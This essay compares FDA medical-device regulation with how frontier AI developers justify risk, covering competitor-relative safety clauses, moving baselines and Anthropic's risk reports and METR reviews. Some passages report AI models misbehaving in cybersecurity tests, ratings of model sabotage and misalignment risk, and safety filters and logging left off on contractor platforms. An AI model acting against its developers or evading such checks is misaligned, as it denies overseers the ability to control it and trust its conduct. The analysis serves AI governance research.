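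The researchers also found that manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched predicates with no serious recall to have a descendant that was itself seriously recalled (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This is a strong association, but it does not prove that the descendants inherited a flaw. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and matching may not fully remove that difference. A recall can also result from a bad production batch rather than a design flaw. The finding is still a good reason to check why a predicate failed before relying on it.

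The FDA declined to abolish the process in 2011. The defence of the process is that regulators have already sorted devices into classes by risk, and that moderate-risk devices must often meet special requirements, such as performance standards, as well as being equivalent to an existing device. Requiring full approval for every improved catheter would also delay many useful changes. These arguments are persuasive for familiar devices with long safety records, but much less so for the ASR XL, because the earlier devices in its lineage differed from it in important ways.

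The agency has tried to fix the weakest points. In 2018 it announced that nearly 20% of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and that it wanted manufacturers to use newer ones. In 2019 it began letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of testing against a particular predicate. This makes the process less of a comparison, since clearing a slightly worse device does not lower the published criteria. A 2023 draft guidance advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

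### The railway rule

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. As with the "globally at least equivalent" rule mentioned earlier, only the total risk counts.

Suppose collisions kill two passengers per decade on an old metro line and its platform doors kill one. On a driverless replacement carrying the same number of passengers, collisions would kill an average of 0.5 per decade and the doors would kill two. Total deaths would fall from 3 to 2.5 per decade, so the new line passes the comparison even though its doors would kill more people.

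Under 510(k), a manufacturer can choose an old predicate as long as it is still legal, but a railway regulator that applies GAMAB compares a new system with the current state of the art, so the standard rises as railways get safer. The risk is also easier to calculate, because railways have decades of accident records and passengers use a new line much as they used the old one.

### Comparing AI models with competitors' models

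According to Williams and colleagues, by October 2025 the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's February 2025 framework set its critical threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, if two companies each released a model sufficient for an attack, neither model would reach the threshold because neither would be unique.

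Google DeepMind's framework lets the company adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Stelling and colleagues gave the company a lower score on risk tolerance because it lets risk relative to competitors justify deployment. Anthropic has also had a rule about marginal risk.

OpenAI's clause is among the most detailed. It is in section 4.3 of the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the second, which dates from April 2025. The framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened,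 and then meet three conditions:

- It assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, but the reasoning behind it has some merit. If terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's model, refusing to provide it may inconvenience legitimate biologists without stopping an attack. The third condition also prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer.

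But that condition still allows a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could block only 60% and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the first condition could prevent this, and the framework does not define a "meaningful" increase.

Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor in ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply only to formal adjustments under section 4.3, not to these decisions. By contrast, the rules for accepting residual risk in the *Frontier Governance Framework* contain no clause about competitors.

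OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models. The announcement does not mention the clause about competitors.

### Whether a rival's model really makes a difference

Williams and colleagues argue that a company must establish three things to use such a clause properly, and that each is difficult. First, it must establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required its stricter safeguards. Second, the company must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although rivals keep some of them secret. Third, it must show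 that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

For deliberate misuse, the last step assumes that criminals know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 20 groups want help with a weapon, but only 4 know that a little-known rival's model would provide it. If a company with a famous chatbot removes its safeguards, the other 16 may get help too. Criminals may also combine two models with different strengths to do something they couldn't do with either one alone.

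The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users, so a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls marginal risk an excuse for building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers with a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. But marginal risk, properly calculated, does not excuse that laboratory. If an equally careless laboratory already exists and their accidents are independent, adding this one raises the monthly chance of at least one pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, which is almost as much risk as the first laboratory added.

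A company can therefore cite a rival's model as an excuse only if the two are substitutes, so that anyone the company refuses will get the same help elsewhere. Even then, courts might not accept the excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems would still hold each one liable.

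### The Code of Practice's reference models

The EU's Code of Practice uses comparison more cautiously. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" on a particular systemic risk if it compares well with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which in practice makes it easier to use one of its own models than a rival's closed one.

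The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. There must also be no other known difference that is likely to increase the risk. A model that meets all three conditions does not need the independent external evaluation that the code normally requires for that risk.

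This resembles 510(k), including the special treatment of products that were already on the market. But the code does not allow a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. It also lets the comparison justify less testing, but not weaker safeguards.

The code does allow one comparison with other companies' models. Developers normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but they are exempt if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, adopts the same rule. The exemption is sensible if the model is weaker in every dangerous respect and not just on average, because a thief would then have little reason to steal it. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may use competitors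 as a baseline for safety measures, as opposed to security.

### Moving baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*: a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They find that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. A post-AI baseline shifts with every release, so each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

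Suppose the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack was 0.1% before AI, and each new model raises the current figure by a fifth:

| Release | Yearly probability | Increase over previous release | Increase over pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.12% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| 5th | 0.25% | 0.04 points | 0.15 points |
| 10th | 0.62% | 0.10 points | 0.52 points |

If a regulator limited the increase over the pre-AI baseline to 0.15 percentage points, it would stop the sixth release. If it applied the same limit to the increase over the previous release, it would allow all ten, and an attack would be six times as likely as before AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth. It particularly objects to companies that justify releasing a model's weights by comparing the model with their own previous release.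 That baseline can hardly ever fall, because nobody can recall the earlier weights.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless company gives the others a reason to weaken their safeguards. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Koessler and colleagues add that companies might even include in the comparison the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it predicted that the others would.

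A developer can fairly object that a pre-AI baseline counts risks its model does not cause. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a second one with the same abilities may add very little, and banning the second would not return the risk to its 2023 level. This is a good argument about what one company can achieve, but it does not show whether the total risk is acceptable, so both baselines are needed. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. No developer can do the last of these alone, so it probably requires a regulator that tracks the combined risk from all models.

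### When people use the new model differently

Comparing a new model with an existing one could avoid the main difficulty with general-purpose models, which is that nobody can list all their uses. In the notation used earlier for net benefit, the expected harm from each use is *n* × *p* × *s*, where *n* is the number of people, *p* is the probability of harm and *s* is its severity. If the same people do the same things with both models, *n* is the same for each use. If the new model is also no more likely to cause harm in any use, and the harm is no more severe, it is at least as safe overall, whatever the values of *n*. The developer still has to test a good range of uses, but doesn't need to know how common each one is.

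The condition fails when a better model changes what people do. In this invented example, the new model makes half as many harmful errors as the old one in both uses:

| Use | People, old model | Harmed | People, new model | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about symptoms | 10 million | 100 | 10 million | 50 |
| Choosing a drug dose without a doctor | 100,000 | 100 | 1 million | 500 |
| Total | | 200 | | 550 |

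The new model is safer in each use but harms almost three times as many people, because more people rely on it for a dangerous decision. Whether the extra 900,000 people are worse off depends on what they would have done otherwise. The new model harms 450 of them. If they had instead asked doctors who harmed 1 patient in 10,000, 90 would have been harmed. If they had guessed and harmed themselves 1 time in 500, 1,800 would have been harmed. The developer therefore still has to find out who is using the model, for what, and instead of what, even though the comparison was supposed to make that unnecessary.

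People may also use a new model differently because it is cheaper, connects to more tools, or can work for hours without supervision. A company that let the old model draft emails may let the new one send them. The new model may write better emails, but its mistakes now reach customers before anyone at the company has read them.

Sometimes the earlier model offers no useful comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Comparing Astra with OpenAI's earlier models can show that this ability is new, but not how much harm it might do or whether that harm is acceptable. A device that raises different questions of safety can't be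 cleared by comparison under 510(k). A sensible rule for AI models would likewise allow comparison only for updates that add no dangerous abilities and that people will use in much the same way as a model whose risks have already been fully assessed.

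## Developers' own judgments that benefits justify risks

When a model has dangerous abilities that no earlier model had, comparing it with older products cannot show whether its risk is acceptable. The developer can instead argue, as a device manufacturer does, that its benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted this approach in February 2026. It now publishes regular reports on whether and why it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their remaining risks.

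Of the alternatives, this is the closest in form to the FDA's benefit-risk determination. But Anthropic judges its own products, and it does so without specified patients or a specified use.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The aim was to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. From the second version on, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach the same capability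 without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For example, Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections against the use of its models to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It recommends much stronger security for models that could help to design new kinds, but does not commit to providing it unilaterally.

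Anthropic no longer commits to pausing. An April amendment clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes).

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and make a "risk-benefit determination", in which it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy gives no criterion for accepting the risks and no method for comparing them with the benefits.

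Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board.

Anthropic has extra duties if it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and it defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add little. It must then describe:

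- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors,
- how this comparison affected its assessment,
- what benefits there are in keeping its models available or developing more capable ones, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This is a sensible precaution, because a company can use a rival's carelessness to justify many risks of its own. But the extra duties apply only when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, so a company that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to rate the risk a little lower.

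### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If one of them paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

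Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 1% if three leading developers all pause, 4.5% if none does, and 5% if only the most careful one does. All three would be better off pausing together. But if the most careful developer cannot persuade the others, pausing alone raises the risk from 4.5% to 5%.

The conclusion depends on the difference between 4.5% and 5%. If pausing alone would reduce the risk to 4%, the same reasoning would favour a pause. This could happen if the company's own models were a large part of the danger, or if its pause alarmed a government into acting. Williams and Freund consider the second possibility realistic enough to count its loss as a drawback of the new policy. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which the company acknowledges a high risk but defends deployment will not have the same effect.

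The argument is also available to every developer. If each of the three believes that it is the most careful, none of them pauses.

Anthropic partly addresses this with conditional promises. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly advanced models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will at least match their efforts, and delay its own models until it can. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop such a model, it will also require a strong safety argument, and delay if necessary. Such promises work well for a collective-action problem because each company can offer to cooperate without committing to do so alone. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

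Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. If it had kept the commitment and used the exception in the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The old rules also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a new level of capability, since this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they would rather the company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

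They also warn that other developers may weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable in return. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as requiring board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. This last criticism is difficult to answer because a board vote would put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage.

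### What the February report counted as a benefit

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's activities as a whole instead of a single model. It rated the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging an organisation's work as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of them helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research, in which AI speeds up science faster than society can manage, as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

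Anthropic describes three ways it believes it does good as a frontier AI company. It puts extra effort into especially valuable applications, such as medicine and education. It develops safety methods and makes them cheap enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require. It also informs the public and policymakers about what AI can do, with more credibility than it would have if it did not build leading models.

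Most of the evidence consists of examples, including published methods for testing models and support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The few figures include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofit organisations and a count of more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's connections to research tools in the previous 28 days. These figures measure what the company offers and how many people use it, but not what those people achieved as a result. Anthropic did not estimate the total benefit or numerically compare any benefit with risk.

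It concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It added that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

Anthropic counted only the good it does beyond what the industry as a whole would do anyway. This is more careful than it may seem, because most people who use Claude for programming could use a rival's model instead. Consider an invented model with these yearly benefits and expected harms:

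| | Total | Extra, if rivals would otherwise serve the same users |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm | $120 billion | $10 billion |

The harm exceeds the benefit in both columns. But a developer that compared the total benefit with the extra harm would find an apparent gain of $90 billion. Anthropic avoided the worst version of this mistake by leaving out benefits that rivals would provide anyway.

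Anthropic was less thorough about the harm that comes from being a leading developer. Its models may speed up the whole industry, for instance when competitors train models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic called such effects a meaningful caveat to its ratings and hard to quantify, but did not weigh them against the benefits.

In effect, the February argument was that the risks were low enough for even modest benefits to justify them. That is a reasonable way to decide without precise numbers, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as the risk ratings.

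### Higher risks and the same conclusion in August

Anthropic later changed some of those ratings. In an interim report on a more capable model, Mythos Preview, it still judged the overall risk very low but higher than for its previous models. It also said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low. In August it published the next full edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July.

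The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' or users' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but that it had raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Anthropic's report includes a review by one of its own models, according to which senior staff had argued on both sides.

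Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases without checks that could have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that reviewers would have needed to notice a problem.

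Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but concluded that other problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

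The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic now says the risk at the time was low rather than very low. Anthropic's first risk-benefit determination therefore rested partly on a rating the company no longer accepts.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, reviews Anthropic's August report section by section. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade would fit about ten such groups.

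A risk that Anthropic calls "low" is not necessarily small compared with the benefits, because even a small probability can mean a large expected loss. Anthropic noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its estimates range from about 0.0005% to 0.2% a year, and the top of that range would imply at least tens of billions. These estimates seem to describe the danger as a whole, so Anthropic's models would account for only part of it.

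The benefits that Mowshowitz lists from the August report are all qualitative. They include the cautious release of Mythos Preview, limits on the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for state safety laws, strong safeguards, alignment research, and openness about risks. Anthropic again concluded from these that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

Several of these items are ways of reducing risk. A safeguard on Anthropic's own models already lowers the company's estimate of the remaining risk, so listing it as a benefit too would count it twice. It would be a separate benefit only if it also made other companies' models safer, for example because they copied it.

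The unchanged conclusion could still be right, because the benefits may have grown or may already have exceeded the risks by a wide margin in February. But Anthropic has not stated how large the margin is or what rating would reverse its conclusion, so readers cannot tell how much closer the August risks brought it to stopping.

### What outside reviewers found

The first outside assessment found a weakness in the February evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do research on its own had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher.

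METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and such surveys are known to be hard to calibrate. If one in eight of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have a 12% chance of including none of them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

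METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the published evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An FDA reviewer who finds the evidence inadequate can refuse approval until the manufacturer provides more. METR, by contrast, had no power to delay a release, and its review appeared in May, when the model was already on sale.

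Reviewers' access has varied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August section on misalignment for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but reviewers are less independent when they need the company's permission to publish.

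METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is AI's contribution to research roughly doubling the pace of AI progress.

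Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The central estimate supports the public wording, but is much less reassuring than that wording alone.

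In a separate investigation, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic was slightly more cautious, stating in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026).

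Anthropic had changed the definition of this threshold on 8 July, a week before the end of the period the August report covers. Under the new wording, AI does not meet the threshold if it merely keeps progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic says the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress is weaker evidence of this. In May it had also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons, from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that the company thinks its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new definition.

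Both changes may be improvements. But a company that redefines a threshold when its models are close to it invites the same suspicion as a device manufacturer that changes its acceptance criteria after seeing the test results. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to redefine thresholds whenever crossing them seems harmless to the companies, and would like them to honour their thresholds even then.

Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a legitimate safety concern, but the public has to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

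The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from assessing the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, but did not for the August report. Reviewers are supposed to assess the information, the reasoning, any disagreements with the main claims and possible ways to reduce risk. Benefits are not on this list, and each of METR's reviews covered a section about one kind of risk. METR therefore tested some of the risk ratings but not the judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks.

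### Other developers

Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Regulators may receive similar information from other companies under Californian and EU rules, but the public generally does not see it.

The provisions described earlier from the xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks mostly concern the size of a harm or the behaviour of competitors. None requires the company to show that a model's benefits outweigh its residual risk.

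Like a fixed limit, such a rule prevents a company from openly excusing a dangerous model by pointing to its benefits. But a company that releases a model with some remaining risk presumably believes the release is worth it, and if it does not explain why, nobody can challenge its reasons. Outsiders could find faults in Anthropic's argument because the company had published it.

### Comparison with the FDA's judgment

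The FDA's decision on the Maestro obesity implant shows how much less specific Anthropic's determination is:

| | FDA, Maestro implant | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Adults within a range of BMI | Society in general |
| In which use | Treating obesity | No particular use |
| Evidence of benefit | A randomised trial against sham surgery | Examples chosen by the company |
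| Who bears the risk | The same patients | Everyone, including people who never use the model |
| Who decides | A regulator, after consulting an outside panel | The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The most important difference is what counts as a benefit. The FDA considered whether the implant helped patients lose weight. If its manufacturer had argued that approval would keep the company in business so it could develop safer implants and advise the government on obesity, the FDA would not have counted that as a health benefit of using the device. Much of Anthropic's case consists of arguments like this.

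If Anthropic's methods make other companies' models safer, they could prevent far more harm than its own models cause. But this argument applies almost equally well to any release that keeps Anthropic among the leading developers, so it does not help distinguish a model that is worth its risks from one that isn't. It also becomes stronger as the competition becomes more dangerous, because a careful company's influence is then worth more, so it could justify accepting more risk when the risk is already rising.

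Anthropic could support its case with better evidence. For example, it could give its research tools to randomly chosen laboratories and compare their discoveries with those of laboratories without the tools. It could count how many competitors adopt a safety method and test whether their models become harder to misuse. It could also compare an unrestricted release with a restricted one, as the FDA considers whether limiting a device to trained clinicians would improve the balance of benefits and risks. This evidence would cover only some of the benefits, but it would be much more informative than the number of scientists who use a tool.

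Even with better evidence, the developer would still be deciding a question in which it has a large financial interest. Suppose a release would bring society benefits worth $8 billion, including $2 billion in profit for the developer, but cause expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer would have to pay for only $100 million of that harm, it would gain $1.9 billion from a release that costs society a net $2 billion. Its executives might sincerely judge the release justified, because when the estimates of benefit and harm are both vague, a small bias in each is enough to change the answer.

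Mowshowitz accepts that several of the claimed benefits have some merit, but thinks Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about whether they are sufficient. Williams and Freund similarly object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The best defence of Anthropic judging for itself whether benefits justify risks is that nobody else currently has both the information and the responsibility to do so, and that the company has been unusually willing to publish embarrassing facts about itself. It disclosed a gap in its biological safeguards and corrected an earlier rating. It also shares the full report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. These measures make it harder for the company to hide a known problem, but they do much less to correct an honest, overly favourable view of its own importance, which its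 employees may well share.

Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest without waiting for a regulator. It could require the Trust to approve every risk-benefit determination, not only those that depend heavily on marginal risk. It could also state in advance which risk ratings would be too high for the benefits it claims. An independent body would be better still, but like Anthropic, it would have difficulty adding up the benefits of a model that has no particular use.

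## Restricted access, monitoring and withdrawal as conditions of release

A developer or regulator that cannot list a model's uses can still limit who uses it, how much, and for how long. It can also monitor that use and treat the decision to accept the risk as provisional. If the decision is wrong, fewer people suffer before someone reverses it.

Suppose *N* people use a product, it seriously harms a fraction *p* of them each month, and its maker takes *t* months to notice the problem and withdraw the product. Then, roughly:

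People harmed before withdrawal = N × p × t

Suppose each person with access to a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed by it each month. If 10,000 people have access, the product harms about one person a month, and a developer that needs five cases to recognise the pattern will withdraw the product after about five months, with five people harmed. If 100 million people have access, the product harms about 10,000 people in the first month.

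A developer also learns less from a small release. A harm that affects one user in a million each month has about a 1% chance of appearing in any given month among 10,000 users, but would affect 100 people a month among 100 million. A developer can expand access in stages, but the early stages will probably miss the rarest harms, like the first reviews in the hypothetical acne pilot. Staged release also works only if the first harms are small enough to learn from, which an engineered epidemic would not be.

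### What the FDA can do after approval

The FDA already accepts some devices provisionally. It can require further studies, restrict who may use a device, collect reports of injuries and seek a recall.

The FDA required a five-year study of the Maestro obesity implant. That is long enough to show whether patients regain the weight they lost, but with a minimum of only 100 patients, the study can do little to rule out rare deaths. Even if none of those 100 patients died, the risk of death could still be as high as about 3%.

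Study results can also arrive late. The final results for transvaginal mesh came after the FDA had ended its sale for prolapse repair. In the seven years between the FDA's first orders for studies and the end of sales, surgeons could keep implanting the mesh without good evidence that it was better than ordinary surgery.

Hospitals and doctors have to apply the restrictions on a medical device, and the manufacturer cannot block the use of its implant in a particular operation. A company that hosts an AI model has more control. It can check who opens an account, although people can lie about who they are, and it can cap the number of requests and refuse individual ones.

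AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes two ways of finding harm after a drug or device goes on sale. In passive surveillance, the FDA relies on doctors, insurers and companies to report incidents. In active surveillance, it searches electronic health records for signs of harm. Passive surveillance failed with power morcellators, since nobody reported the spread of cancer for more than 20 years. If a device injures ten patients and doctors report one injury in 20, there is a 60% chance that the FDA receives no report.

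Searching health records does not depend on a doctor deciding that an injury is worth reporting. But AI developers have no equivalent records, and the institute leaves open what they could use instead.

A recall can limit harm but not undo it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts how an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in 1937. The company had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, but by the time they had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died.

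The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has significantly less power, and uses it less successfully, once a product is on the market. Before approval, a company cannot sell the product without satisfying the agency. Afterwards, the agency has to find any problems itself while the company is already earning money. The FDA keeps some influence because most companies will need its approval for their next product. On this evidence, monitoring and recalls usefully supplement a careful decision before release but are a poor replacement for it.

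### Licensing frontier models

Several proposals would therefore require a developer to obtain a regulator's approval before it releases a frontier model. *Certified Safe* describes one in detail, which it bases mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would apply to models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its expected abilities and the security measures, and the regulator decides whether training may begin.
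2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document that sets the legal conditions of deployment and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

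The process starts before training because someone could steal a model as soon as it exists, and a company could otherwise use an unapproved model internally. The deployment conditions in step 4 would partly serve the purpose of an intended use, since they could limit who gets access and how.

The paper identifies five main difficulties:

- Companies might deploy models without permission, for example internally.
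- Regulators would need a specific and complete list of requirements.
- Each requirement would need a reliable test.
- A threshold based on computation might not separate dangerous models from safe ones.
- The process might slow down American innovation.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on the second difficulty. Aviation regulators know what an aircraft is for, so they can write down most of what it must do safely, but a list of requirements for a general-purpose model can cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. *Certified Safe* treats better tests and a clearer definition of readiness as urgent work that must come before any licensing scheme.

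The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It considers general-purpose models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices, and more novel. It recommends that regulators require approval for the model, with independent audits and possibly real-world trials. In critical areas, existing regulators would also approve each application built on the model. After release, developers and the platforms that host models would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

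The Ada Lovelace Institute is also concerned that high compliance costs could protect large companies from smaller competitors, and that regulators might depend too much on the industry's expertise. It adds that the FDA's methods might miss systemic risks and unexpected abilities, because the agency mostly assesses devices in narrow contexts.

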